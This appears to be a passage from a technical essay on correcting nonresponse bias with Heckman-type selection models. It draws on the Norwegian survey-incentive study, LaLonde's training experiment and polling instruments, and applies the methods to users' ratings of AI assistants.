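Pfaffermayr ran simulations with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 cases, of which 37% or 49% had no recorded outcome. When the errors were normal and their correlation was 0.4 or −0.4, the test rejected about as often as it should. At correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 it rejected slightly too often, especially with 500 cases. With 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.8, it rejected about 6% of true models instead of 5%. Larger samples reduced this problem only slowly. A weaker instrument made it worse but reduced the test's power only a little. Pfaffermayr recommends the test for samples of at least 1,000.

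The test usually detected a skewed outcome error when the correlation between the two errors, ρ, was moderate. It detected a skewed selection error only when ρ was strong, because the selection error affects the shape of the outcomes only through that correlation. In the running example, ρ is about −0.16, so the selection error accounts for less than 3% of the variance in u. A test based on the shape of the ratings would therefore provide very little information about reluctance.

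The same test could also reject for an unimportant reason. Ratings from 1 to 10 are whole numbers with a floor and a ceiling, so they can't be exactly normal, and a large enough sample will show it. The two-step correction can still work with non-normal outcomes. Montes-Rojas (2008), in *Robust misspecification tests for the Heckman's two-step estimator*, points out that the two-step correction needs only two properties of the errors:

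- the selection error v is normal;
- the average of the outcome error u is a linear function of v.

In a simple experiment with a separate response rate for each arm and no other features, the operator can satisfy the condition on v by definition, because any continuous measure of reluctance can be rescaled to be normal. The substantive assumption is that the average outcome is linear in this rescaled measure, or equivalently that m(u) is linear in the normal quantile.

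Montes-Rojas tests the two conditions separately. He adds terms to the joint normal density for skewness and heavy or light tails, including terms for how the two errors vary together. He then tests whether the terms relevant to each condition are zero. The robust versions of his tests adjust for the other terms, which makes them less likely to reject because of a small departure from normality that is harmless to the two-step correction.

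In his simulations of 1,000 cases with normal errors, tests of full joint normality rejected 9% to 15% of true models at a nominal 5% level. After two-step estimation, one robust version of the separate tests rejected normality of v in 4% to 6% of samples and linearity in about 7%. He also simulated a normal selection error and made the average outcome depend on the square of that error. The same version rejected linearity in 73% of these samples and normality of v in only 5%, so it identified the condition that had failed. But the tests hardly responded to another form of nonlinearity, even when it was severe.

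Montes-Rojas also applied the tests to a well-known dataset of 753 married women, 428 of whom worked. The robust tests did not reject either condition in most versions of the analysis, but 428 outcomes are a small sample for detecting moderate departures. The unadjusted tests strongly rejected the model in some cases where the two-step estimate of the error correlation was close to 1 or −1, with statistics as high as 523 against a critical value of 5.99.

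Some tests check more of the model at once. Lapenta (2019), in *A Bootstrap Specification Test for Semiparametric Models with Generated Regressors*, estimates the response rate without assuming a distribution and then checks whether the residuals are still related to the features or the response rate. If they are, the outcome equation is wrong. Acerenza, Bartalotti and Veneri (2026), in *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Tobit Models*, studied a related model in which an outcome is recorded as zero whenever its underlying value is negative. They derived equations that together detect every observable violation, not just unusual skewness or tails. Their test rejected an instrumental-variable version of this model that an earlier study had used for married women's working hours. A rejection by either test doesn't necessarily show which assumption failed.

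### Adding a third arm

With two arms, the Heckman model has as many parameters as observed numbers, so it fits the averages exactly even if it is wrong. A third arm adds two observed numbers but only one parameter, its selection index, which leaves one prediction to check.

Suppose a more insistent request raises the response rate to 40%, where λ is 0.966. The Heckman model predicts an average recorded rating of 5.81 − 0.39 × 0.966 = 5.43. If m(u) is linear in u, the predicted average is 4.9 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.70. The table adds two of the other shapes that fit the original arms.

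| Shape of m(u) | Predicted average at a 40% response rate | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|
| Level at 5.3 beyond u = 0.15 | 5.26 | 5.29 |
| Linear in the t quantile, 3 degrees of freedom | 5.35 | 5.53 |
| Linear in the normal quantile (Heckman) | 5.43 | 5.81 |
| Linear in u | 5.70 | 6.90 |

The third arm can distinguish the normal shape from the straight line, given enough ratings. With 2,500 ratings per arm, the difference between the third average and the Heckman prediction has a standard error of 0.13, mostly from uncertainty in the prediction. If the straight line is correct, the third average will be about two standard errors from the Heckman prediction, which is borderline. If the Heckman model is correct, the third average will be only 1.2 standard errors from the straight line's less precise prediction. With 10,000 ratings per arm, these distances double.

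Distinguishing the normal shape from the t shape is harder because their predictions differ by only 0.08 points. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the operator needs about 25,000 ratings per arm. At a 5% response rate, the arm without a request needs half a million conversations. The averages over all users under the two shapes differ by 0.28 points.

A mismatch would not show which assumption had failed. The average outcome might not be linear in the selection error, the error correlation might differ between arms, or the stronger request might change ratings. A match could also be misleading. To reach 40%, the operator might have to block the next answer until users rate the last one, which could irritate them. If the straight line were correct but the irritation lowered ratings by 0.27 points, the third average would be 5.43, as the Heckman model predicts.

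Even if the rating request is valid and the model matches the recorded data perfectly, 60% of users still give no rating. The third arm's average of 5.43 implies that users between u = 0.15 and u = 0.40 give an average rating of 5.57. The Heckman model predicts an average of 6.07 for the remaining 60%, which again makes the overall average 5.81. If the remaining 60% would instead average 5.57, the overall average would be 5.51, but the recorded ratings in all three arms would not change.

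The table sets out the tests for each assumption and their limits.

| Assumption | What could refute it | Data needed | What stays untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are MAR | Recorded outcomes differ between arms with different response rates | A valid instrument | Whether the instrument itself caused the difference |
| The instrument changes the response rate | Response rates are equal across arms | A log that includes unrecorded interactions | Nothing, given enough data |
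| Exclusion alone | The integrated envelope exceeds 100% (Kitagawa) | Arms whose response rates add up to more than 100% | Any effect on outcomes that keeps the total at or below 100% |
| Exclusion and a common direction of effect | An outcome is rarer, as a share of all interactions, where the response rate is higher (Huber and Mellace) | Two arms with the full distribution of outcomes | Effects that the extra raters hide |
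| Joint normality | Residuals have the wrong skewness or tails (Pfaffermayr) | At least 1,000 cases | The shape of the selection error when ρ is near zero |
| Average outcome linear in the selection error | Extra terms differ from zero (Montes-Rojas), or a third arm misses its predicted average | Many recorded outcomes, or at least three arms | The shape of m(u) beyond the highest response rate |
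| Same error correlation in every arm | A third arm misses its predicted average | At least three arms | Whether the correlation or another assumption caused the miss |
| Form of the outcome equation | Residuals are still related to the features or the response rate (Lapenta) | A log with features and varied response rates | The equation where there are no recorded outcomes |

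## Tests of the correction against known outcomes

To measure how wrong a correction is about people who never respond, researchers need those people's outcomes from another source. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) linked a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown to administrative records of earnings and employment for everyone the national statistics agency had invited. They could then apply each correction to the participants alone and compare the result with the records for everyone invited. The *Review of Economic Studies* later published the study, with an abstract that reports the same main findings.

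### Higher response, larger bias

In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults to complete a questionnaire, 92% of them online. It randomly assigned them a chance from zero to 10% of receiving a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed it. Dutz and colleagues grouped these chances into three arms: no incentive, low (1% or 5%) and high (7% or 10%). The table gives the online group's results from the 2022 revision of their working paper.

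| | No incentive | Low | High | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 45.7% | 47.5% | 51.6% | |
| Employed before lockdown | 62.9% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| Employed after lockdown | 57.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 49.4% |
| Monthly earnings before lockdown | $3,666 | $3,820 | $4,030 | $3,096 |
| Lost over 20% of earnings | 12.8% | 15.1% | 16.2% | 14.8% |

Participants in every arm were more likely to have jobs than the people invited. The error for employment before the lockdown was largest in the arm with the highest response rate, because the incentive attracted people who were even less like the nonparticipants. J-PAL, a research centre that publishes guidance on surveys, had advised that the risk of bias rises with the share of missing responses, but it changed this advice, citing the study.

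Reweighting did not remove the error. Weights based on municipal data, such as unemployment and median income, barely changed the estimates. Weights based on each person's age, gender, schooling and immigration status lowered the estimate of prior employment in the high-incentive arm from 67.5% to 64.1%, which removed about a third of the error. But these weights made the estimates of lost earnings and lost jobs worse in both incentive arms. In the high-incentive arm, for example, they raised the estimated share of people with large earnings losses from 16.2% to 19.5%, when the true share was 14.8%.

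### Comparing answers across arms

If participation is unrelated to the outcome, participants' averages should differ between the incentive arms only by chance, so an analyst could have detected bias without the administrative records by comparing the arms. Dutz and colleagues made this comparison for four survey questions about lost work. The share of participants who had been furloughed or become unemployed was 3.4% with no incentive, 4.7% with a low one and 6.8% with a high one (p < 0.01). The share who had applied for unemployment benefits rose from 7.5% to 8.7% and 10.4% (p = 0.06). Reweighting by personal characteristics usually widened the gaps between arms.

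The incentive does not seem to have changed people's answers, since 98% of answers about benefit applications matched the records, and this share was nearly the same in every arm.

Equal averages can still be biased, however. Among participants, employment after the lockdown was between 57.1% and 58.1% in all three arms, a difference well within chance, but the true figure was 49.4%.

### Corrected estimates of employment

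The next table compares several estimates of employment before the lockdown. The corrections use only the arms with no incentive and a high incentive.

| Method | Estimated share employed |
|---|---|
| Participants' average, by arm | 63% to 68% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds using random assignment | 34% to 83% |
| m(u) linear in u | 77% |
| Heckman model | 83% |
| True share | 57% |

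The worst-case bounds allow for anywhere from none to all of the nonparticipants having jobs. They contain the true value but are too wide to be much use. The Heckman estimate is 26 points too high, compared with 6 to 11 points for the uncorrected averages.

The Heckman estimate is also as high as it could be. In the no-incentive arm, employed participants made up about 29% of everyone invited, and 54% of those invited did not take part. The employment rate would therefore be 83% if every nonparticipant had a job. The estimate implies that practically all of them did, when the actual share was about half.

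The estimated error correlation reaches its limit of −1 because of the people who took part only for the incentive. Dutz and colleagues estimated their employment rate at 102%, with a standard error of 20 points. The calculation is the same as the one for the average rating among the extra 10% of users in the running example, and sampling error can push the result above 100%. A bivariate probit cannot produce a rate above 100%, so it fits best with the correlation at −1, where it gives a rate of 83%. An analyst could have noticed this warning sign without the administrative records.

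The linear version has the same problem. A straight line through the two arms' averages would give an employment estimate of 105%. The estimate is 77% only because Dutz and colleagues required m(u) to stay between 0 and 1.

Weaker assumptions also failed. The people who joined for the incentive had higher earnings, so the researchers assumed only that m(u) never falls as reluctance increases. This gave a range of $5,813 to $8,463 for monthly earnings, far above the true $3,096.

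### People who declined and people who never saw the invitation

Dutz and colleagues concluded that m(u) must rise and then fall, and they suggest that there were two kinds of nonparticipants. Active nonparticipants saw the invitation but declined because the incentive was too small, while passive nonparticipants never saw it. If active nonparticipants have more work than participants and passive nonparticipants have less, an incentive provides information only about the active ones. Users who never notice a request to rate an AI assistant are also passive nonparticipants.

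The evidence comes from a reminder that the agency sent on 27 April. The table groups invitees by what it took for them to respond, with standard errors in brackets.

| Who takes part | Share of those invited | Employed before lockdown | Monthly earnings before lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reminder, with or without an incentive | 38.4% | 65% (1) | $3,746 (116) |
| Before the reminder, only with an incentive | 5.1% | 92% (20) | $6,766 (1,900) |
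| After the reminder, with or without an incentive | 7.2% | 55% (3) | $3,244 (256) |
| After the reminder, only with an incentive | 0.9% | Too few to estimate | Too few to estimate |
| Never | 48.4% | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The people who responded to the incentive appear to have had more work than the early participants, while those who responded after the reminder had less.

The Heckman model ranks everyone on a single scale of reluctance. People who never see the invitation fall at the far end of that scale, whatever they would have decided, because no incentive can change whether they respond. If they are 40% of the population, m(u) can drop abruptly at u = 0.6. The highest response rate in the survey was 51.6%, so the recorded data cannot show the drop.

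Dutz and colleagues therefore built a model with two scales. A person takes part by time t when offered incentive z if

S ≤ t and V ≤ η(z)

Here S indicates when the person sees the invitation (1 before the reminder, 2 after it, 3 never). V is the person's resistance to taking part, and η(z) is the highest resistance that incentive z can overcome.

On its own, this model gives the same wide bounds as random assignment. To narrow them, the researchers assumed that V and S are unrelated. They also assumed that 40% of people never saw the invitation, a figure they chose with the agency's survey experts, and that average outcomes rise with V, fall with S, and depend on each separately. A test of the first assumption did not reject it (p = 0.97), and changing the 40% to 32% or 48% made little difference.

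With these assumptions, the bounds contained the truth for five of six outcomes, while the comparable single-scale model missed it for all six. Making the effect of V linear narrowed the bounds further. The bounds for earnings after the lockdown were $2,342 to $3,546, which contained the true value of $2,981. But the bounds for earnings before the lockdown were $4,171 to $4,376, which is 35% to 41% too high and further from the truth than the uncorrected $3,666 in the no-incentive arm. The estimated share with large earnings losses was 16.5%. The paper's text gives the true share as 16.2%, but its table lists 14.8% for the population and 16.2% for participants in the high-incentive arm.

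The two-scale model does better than the single-scale one, but the comparison was not an independent test. Dutz and colleagues developed the two-scale model after seeing the other methods fail on the same survey, and they chose the directions of its two trends to match the data.

### Reminders as an instrument

An analyst can also use reminders in an ordinary Heckman model. In *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup*, Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) treat people who answer only after a reminder like the extra respondents in an arm with a higher response rate. Everyone gets the same reminders, so the method needs no randomisation. It still assumes joint normality, and it fails if answers change over time or if repeated reminders annoy people into answering carelessly. A second reminder makes the model testable, as a third arm does.

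Harris and colleagues applied the method to a survey of students' plans to become entrepreneurs, where it reduced the estimated gap between men and women from 21 to 19 percentage points. They had no true figure to compare this with, but the Norwegian data include true figures for the outcomes surveyed there. From the early and late participants in the no-incentive arm, the method estimates prior employment at about 52% and monthly earnings at about $3,120, close to the true 57% and $3,096. It is less accurate for large earnings losses, estimating about 12% when the true figure is 14.8%.

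With the same model and normality assumption, the estimate for prior employment is 83% when the incentive is the instrument and 52% when the reminder is. The reminder probably worked better here because many nonparticipants had not seen the invitation. In a survey where most nonparticipants had seen it and declined, the reminder could be the misleading instrument.

### Whether the incentives were too weak

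A simpler explanation for the Heckman model's failure is chance, which could account for much of the miss. The incentives raised the response rate by only 5.9 points, from 45.7% to 51.6%. Between these rates, λ falls from 0.87 to 0.77, so the correction multiplies the gap between the arms by about nine, compared with four in the running example. For earnings before the lockdown, the two-step correction gives roughly $7,000, with a standard error of about $1,900 after allowing for uncertainty in both the averages and the response rates. The true value is about two standard errors from that estimate.

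The arms also differed by chance. In the administrative records, prior employment was about 58.5% among everyone invited in the high-incentive arm and 55.4% in the no-incentive arm. Dutz and colleagues found no significant imbalance across the five original incentive groups (p = 0.19), but this 3.1-point difference is two-thirds the size of the 4.6-point gap between the two arms' participants. The correction treats the whole gap as selection, so it magnifies the chance imbalance too.

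Weak incentives cannot explain the ten-point difference in prior employment between early and late participants, because that difference does not depend on the incentives. It is about three standard errors from zero, so the evidence for passive nonresponse is fairly strong. The evidence that the incentive attracted people with unusually high prior employment is much weaker, since the estimate of 92% has a standard error of 20 points.

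A larger survey with stronger incentives could help separate the two explanations. The Heckman estimate should move towards the truth if imprecision was the main problem, but stay wrong if many people never see the invitation, because a larger prize has no effect on someone who doesn't know about it.

### A job-training experiment

LaLonde (1986) had compared the two-step method with an experiment decades earlier, in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. The experiment randomly assigned disadvantaged workers in a US programme to job training or a control group. Training raised annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national datasets, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), to test whether standard methods would recover those figures.

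This selection problem differs from missing ratings because the data include earnings for both trainees and non-trainees. People who enter training may differ in unobserved ways from those who don't. To correct for this, the two-step method fits a probit for participation in training, then adds a correction term for both groups to the earnings regression. LaLonde tried several sets of instruments, drawn from marital status, number of children, place of residence, earlier employment and earlier welfare receipt. The table shows his estimates in 1982 dollars.

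| Trainees and comparison group | Experiment | Ordinary regression | Two-step with instruments | Two-step without instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, PSID | 851 | 2,097 | 1,129 to 1,564 | 1,747 |
| Women, CPS | 851 | 1,041 | 439 to 1,102 | 805 |
| Men, PSID | 886 | −1,228 | −1,333 to −1,161 | −667 |
| Men, CPS | 886 | −805 | −22 to 13 | 213 |

The two-step estimates were usually closer to the experimental result than the regression estimates, and LaLonde concluded that the method did no worse than the simpler ones and might do better. But the estimates for women varied by $1,308 and those for men by $1,546, depending on the instruments and the comparison group. The two estimates for women that agreed best, $1,129 and $1,102, came from the longest list of instruments. An analyst defending them would have to argue that neither place of residence nor past welfare receipt has any direct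 link to earnings. For men, the estimates without instruments were closest to the experimental result, which suggests that the instruments were poor.

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reviews the debate that followed. In 1989, Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied that specification tests could rule out the worst estimators. That approach did not catch on, because many estimators passed the tests and researchers could not use them to choose among those that did. Ten years later, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental result for a subsample of the men by comparing trainees only with similar non-trainees. Their method assumes that no unobserved differences remain, much as reweighting ratings assumes MAR.

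Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that a range of modern methods gave similar estimates once they compared only similar people. They then ran placebo tests, which estimate the effect of training on earnings from before it began, where the true effect is zero. The results generally did not support the assumption that no unobserved differences remained. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence when they all rest on the same assumption.

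An operator could run a similar check on a feature that it logs for every conversation, such as length. It would apply the correction to the lengths of the rated conversations to estimate the average length of all conversations, then compare that estimate with the true average. Dutz and colleagues used administrative records for this kind of check. A failure would count against the correction, but a good estimate of length would not guarantee that the correction works for satisfaction.

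### Randomised instruments in polling

The political scientist Michael Bailey has argued for building instruments into opinion polls from the start. Bailey points out in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response* (2018) that most conventional surveys lack the information that selection models need. In *Putting It Together* (2024), he recommends that pollsters randomise something that affects response and use it to look for selection on the outcome. If they find none, they should use conventional weights. If they find some, they should use a selection model. The Norwegian figures for employment after the lockdown show a risk in this rule. The averages were nearly equal across the arms, so a pollster following the rule would have used conventional weights, even though the average in every arm was about eight points too high.

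Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, applied the idea to a 2019 survey of 3,573 members of an online panel run by the polling company Ipsos. One arm went straight to political questions, and 61% responded. People in the other arm could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and only the 22% who chose politics counted as respondents. A Heckman correction based on these two rates would multiply the gap between the arms by about 1.9, so this instrument is far stronger than the Norwegian incentives.

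Bailey used a logistic model of response instead of the Heckman model. He estimated the effect of the outcome on response by finding the value that makes the weighted average outcome the same in both arms. Among respondents, 77% said they were absolutely certain to vote in the next election. Conventional weighting reduced this to 75%, while Bailey's estimate was about 57%. He found no sign of selection in approval of President Trump across the whole sample, but among white Midwesterners he estimated approval at 58%, compared with 43% from conventional weighting.

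There was no true figure to compare these estimates with. Bailey notes that 57% is closer to typical midterm turnout, but that answers given on a five-point scale months before an election do not translate directly into turnout.

The model also assumes that the outcome affects response equally in both arms, which is doubtful for this instrument. Nearly all the nonrespondents in the first arm never answered Ipsos, while just over half of those in the second had logged in and chosen another topic. Someone certain to vote is probably much more likely than other people to choose politics over sports, but may be only slightly more likely to log in. In that case, the model would overstate selection in the first arm, and 57% would be too low. Bailey leaves the differences between these types of nonresponse to future work.

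## User ratings of AI systems

The operator of an AI assistant can follow Bailey's advice more easily than a pollster can, because it controls the screen on which people respond. The simplest way to use ratings, however, is to add them up. In spring 2026, Microsoft gave customers of its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant a dashboard with a "satisfaction rate" that aggregates the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of the past 28 days. To correct such a figure for selection, an operator needs an instrument, and satisfaction must affect clicking in the way the model assumes. The second condition is harder to meet for ratings.

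### Possible instruments

If the operator shows a request to rate to a random half of its users, independence holds by design. A request can also change the response rate greatly. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a chatbot that held casual conversations on Amazon's Alexa. At the end of each conversation, Amazon's platform asked users how they felt about speaking with the bot again, on a scale of 1 to 5, and they answered after 43% of some 160,000 conversations. If an operator could compare a group with that response rate to one in which 1% of users rate, the correction would multiply the gap in average ratings between the groups by only about 1.5. A small pop-up in a text window is easier to ignore than a spoken question, so it would probably change the response rate less.

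The exclusion restriction is less secure, because a pop-up can affect the ratings themselves, both by annoying people and by determining when they rate. A user asked as soon as the assistant has written a program can judge it only by how it looks, whereas one who returns unprompted to click a button has probably run it. This difference in timing alone would make the ratings in the two arms measure different things.

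An operator could vary the position of the rating buttons without interrupting users, by showing the buttons in plain view to some and putting them behind a menu for others. It would have to assign the positions at random, because a comparison between phones and desktops would also reflect who uses each device and for what. The weakness is that position has too small an effect on the response rate. Even if a better position doubled the rate from 0.5% to 1%, the correction would multiply the gap in average ratings between the two groups by about 13.

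A reminder after the conversation can reach people who overlooked the buttons. In the Norwegian survey, reminders gave a much better estimate of prior employment than incentives did. But unlike employment before the lockdown, a user's opinion of an answer can change before the reminder arrives, since the user may have learned by then that the program crashes or that the advice worked. The operator can check for this by asking a random sample of early raters to rate the answer again at the time of the reminder and comparing their two ratings.

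Changes to the interface over time are the weakest candidate, because the models, users and tasks change over the same period. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) notes that by May 2024 ChatGPT was offering a list of categories after a thumbs-down, where a year earlier it had offered a text box. It had also begun to ask some users to choose between two answers. In the data that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed, the thumbs-up share rose by about one percentage point a month for ten months. In the earlier thumbs example, adding one percentage point to the share in the request arm raises the estimate from 80% to about 82%.

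A redesign can also change what users express. In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people worked on tasks with ChatGPT and with a version redesigned to make feedback easier. They gave more frequent and higher-quality feedback with the redesigned version. But a version that helps people explain what went wrong may also change whether they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

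### How deployed assistants ask for ratings

Some products already randomise their requests for ratings. Kapa, which supplies assistants that answer questions on other companies' websites, states in *User satisfaction* that each question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey with a scale of 1 to 5, after which the user gets no further survey for 30 days. Anthropic documents a setting in its coding tool Claude Code for the probability that a survey about the session appears "when eligible", and gives 0.05 as the example.

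Other products use fixed rules to decide when to ask for a rating. Quickchat AI's *Conversation Rating* lists three occasions: after the assistant's second message, after 30 minutes of inactivity, and when the user closes the chat. InDebted's *Giving feedback* describes a request that appears at a regular interval, after several answers. Someone who gives up after one bad answer never sees the request, so the independence assumption fails.

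An instrument has to vary the response rate among people who are able to rate. Randomly choosing who sees Kapa's survey does not do this by itself, because people who don't see the survey cannot answer it, which leaves their group with no average rating to compare. Those who do see it still decide whether to answer. The operator could create the needed variation by sending a second request to a random half of those who ignored the first, or by keeping a permanent button with the same scale in both groups.

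Kapa's 30-day pause also affects whose questions lead to a survey. A user who asks ten questions a day waits 2.5 days on average for a survey and then gets none for 30 days, which works out to one survey per 325 questions. A user who asks one question a week gets one per about 29 questions, so each of that user's questions is about eleven times as likely to trigger a survey. The operator can correct for this difference because it knows who was eligible and when.

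According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code's survey records when users select "Dismiss". This helps in studying nonresponse because Anthropic can distinguish people who saw the question and declined to rate from at least some of those who overlooked it. But the survey stores no session data other than the rating, so an analyst cannot include features of the session in the outcome equation. Users and organisations can also change how often the survey appears or switch it off.

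### A valid request that reveals nothing

Suppose an operator solves all of these problems by showing the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in both arms, assigning users at random, and writing a rating request that changes nobody's opinion and deters nobody from rating. Suppose also that 80% of users are satisfied. Without the request, 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users would leave a rating, and the request would triple both rates.

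| | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who rate | 1% | 3% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 4% | 12% |
| Thumbs-up, as a share of all conversations | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Thumbs-down, as a share of all conversations | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Response rate | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Positive share of ratings | 50% | 50% |

Exactly half of the raters in each arm are satisfied, so a bivariate probit with selection gives an error correlation of zero and estimates that 50% of users are satisfied. This estimate is 30 points too low, and more traffic would only narrow the confidence interval around it. Changing the assumed error distribution doesn't help. The extra raters are also half satisfied, so m(u) looks flat and every shape used earlier extends it at 50%, but about 82% of the users who rate in neither arm are satisfied.

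The request meets all four conditions for an instrument, but the assumption that the error correlation is the same in both arms fails. To produce these ratings when 80% of users are satisfied, the correlation would have to be about −0.34 without the request and −0.41 with it. If it had stayed at −0.34, the request would have multiplied the satisfied users' response rate by 3.4 and the dissatisfied users' rate by 2.6, 56% of ratings in the request arm would have been positive, and the probit estimate would have been correct. Whether the estimate is 80% or 50% therefore depends on a modest difference between two multipliers, neither of which the operator can observe.

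The reason is the shortage of equations that Chernozhukov and colleagues describe. Each arm provides two numbers, its thumbs-up and thumbs-down shares, but adds two unknowns, the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The overall share of satisfied users is also unknown, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations. A third arm would not expose the problem here. A request for ratings could multiply both response rates by as much as 25, and half of the ratings would still be positive. At that limit, every dissatisfied user would rate and the overall response rate would be 40%.

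Suppose instead that the request adds three percentage points to both rates, perhaps because a few users in each group answer out of politeness. Satisfied users now rate 4% of the time and dissatisfied users 7%, and the positive share of ratings rises from 50% to 70%. The bivariate probit fits that rise with strong selection, an error correlation of about −0.81, and estimates that 98% of users are satisfied. Zhang and colleagues' assumption about non-response gives almost exactly the true 80%, because the extra raters are a representative mix of users. With the request that triples both rates, the same assumption gives 50%.

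A request can triple both rates just by making more people aware that they can rate. Suppose 20% of users notice the rating buttons, whether or not they are satisfied. Of those who notice, 5% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied users click, which gives rates of 1% and 4%. If a more prominent button raises the share who notice to 60%, both rates triple. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed ChatGPT users in 2023 and found that, among 78 who reported giving no feedback through the interface, the most common reason was not knowing about the option (34.6%). The sample was small and did not represent ChatGPT's users, but it suggests that many people don't know they can give feedback.

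To learn about selection, the operator has to change users' decisions to click, and change them differently for satisfied and dissatisfied users. Getting these passive nonparticipants to notice the button is not enough. If everyone in this example noticed it, 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users would rate, and the positive share would still be 50%. Moving the button may work if angry users search the menus for it and satisfied users don't. Rewards and repeated requests affect the decision more directly, but are also more likely to affect the rating itself.

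### When delighted and angry users both rate

The Heckman model assumes that, other things equal, the chance that a user leaves a rating either only rises or only falls as their opinion of the assistant improves, so it cannot represent delighted and angry users both rating more often than everyone else. Suppose that users with the strongest opinions are four times as likely to rate as other users, and that if everyone answered, the ratings would be distributed as follows.

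| Stars | Share of all users | Chance of rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 40% | 1% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% | 25% |

The average is 3 stars among both all users and the raters. Recording and stars are uncorrelated, so a correction that estimates an error correlation of zero gives the right average. But an operator who counts one-star conversations as failures would estimate a failure rate of 25% from the ratings, while the true rate is 10%. If a request to rate triples every user's chance of rating, the distribution of ratings is the same in both arms. An ordered probit with selection then gives an error correlation of zero and a failure rate of 25%.

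Comparing the whole distribution of ratings between arms can sometimes reveal over-representation of both extremes that a comparison of averages misses. For example, if the request adds five percentage points to every user's chance of rating, the average stays at 3 stars but the share of one-star ratings falls from 25% to 14%. Real distributions are rarely this symmetric, and in an asymmetric one, over-representation of both extremes usually biases the average as well.

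Guo and colleagues avoid the restriction by giving each star level its own chance of being reported. They look for the average with the smallest worst-case error, without estimating those chances, but they need a known minimum for the chance that any user reports a rating. Where only about one user in a hundred rates, that minimum can hardly exceed 1%, so very different patterns of selection remain possible.

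The balance of positive and negative ratings does not show which pattern applies. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of the largest version of Meta's public chatbot liked 4.0% of its turns and disliked 3.0%. In a later set of the bot's conversations, which *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analyses, the figures were 2.3% and 2.2%. A nearly even split would result if users at both extremes rated a mediocre bot, or if most users liked the bot but dissatisfied users were much more likely to click.

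The direction of selection may also depend on how users give feedback. Nam and colleagues scored the sentiment of messages that Google developers typed to their coding assistant, and found that about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. They suggest that users often have to complain or clarify to get a better answer, but don't have to give praise. In contrast, Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings include about four positive for every negative. The products and users differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback channel, but it gives an operator little reason to assume that one product's pattern holds for another.

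As with the Alexa cooking helper, annotators sometimes disagreed with users. In *BlenderBot 3*, paid annotators judged turns that users of a smaller version of Meta's bot had rated, and they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

### Several ratings from one user

The examples so far treat each rating as coming from a different person. In the later set of Meta's conversations, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely than others to give these ratings. Of the respondents who gave them, 53% said they did so about half the time or more when they used ChatGPT. Respondents may overstate how often they rate, and the survey recruited people who had given feedback, but the answers suggest that some users rate out of habit.

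Repeated ratings by the same users make the correction less precise than the same number of independent ratings would. In the running example, the corrected average of 5.81 had a standard error of 0.25, with 2,500 ratings in each arm. If those ratings came from 500 users per arm who gave five each, and ratings by the same user had a correlation of 0.5, each arm would carry about as much information as 833 independent ratings. The standard error would rise to 0.44, and the 95% confidence interval would widen from 5.3–6.3 to 4.9–6.7. An analyst can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples users instead of ratings.

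The operator should also assign users, not conversations, to the arms. A user who sees a rating request learns where the buttons are and becomes more likely to rate later conversations without being asked. If those conversations fall in the arm without a request, the two arms' response rates move closer together, which weakens the instrument and makes the correction less stable.

When a user rates every conversation, that user's average rating is free of selection between good and bad conversations. Relying on such users is a version of identification at infinity, and it could work even when the overall response rate is 1%. The operator would have to assume that habitual raters are as satisfied as other users with the same observed features. That is doubtful if habitual raters use the assistant more, since people who dislike a product tend to stop using it.

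### Prior knowledge in place of an instrument

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, divide conversations into topics and observe the response rate and the positive share of ratings for each topic. As in a single arm of the request example, this leaves two equations with three unknowns per topic: the satisfied share, the satisfied users' response rate and the dissatisfied users' response rate. They supply the missing information through a Bayesian model with informative priors, distributions that express what an operator believes about the response rates before seeing the data.

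Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers of several language models from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, which put the true quality at 0.625. A clustering program grouped the prompts into 18 topics but could not place almost half of the answers, which they dropped.

They then simulated the users. For each topic, they drew the response rate of satisfied users uniformly from 2% to 12%. Dissatisfied users were more likely to rate, by a factor drawn from between 1 and 10. All ratings were truthful. The overall response rate was 16.7%, well above that of most deployed assistants. The table gives the estimates.

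| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.625 | |
| Average of the ratings | 0.262 | |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 0.379 | |
| Bayesian, satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to rate | 0.364 | 0.331 to 0.395 |
| Bayesian, two response rates shared by all topics | 0.847 | 0.832 to 0.860 |
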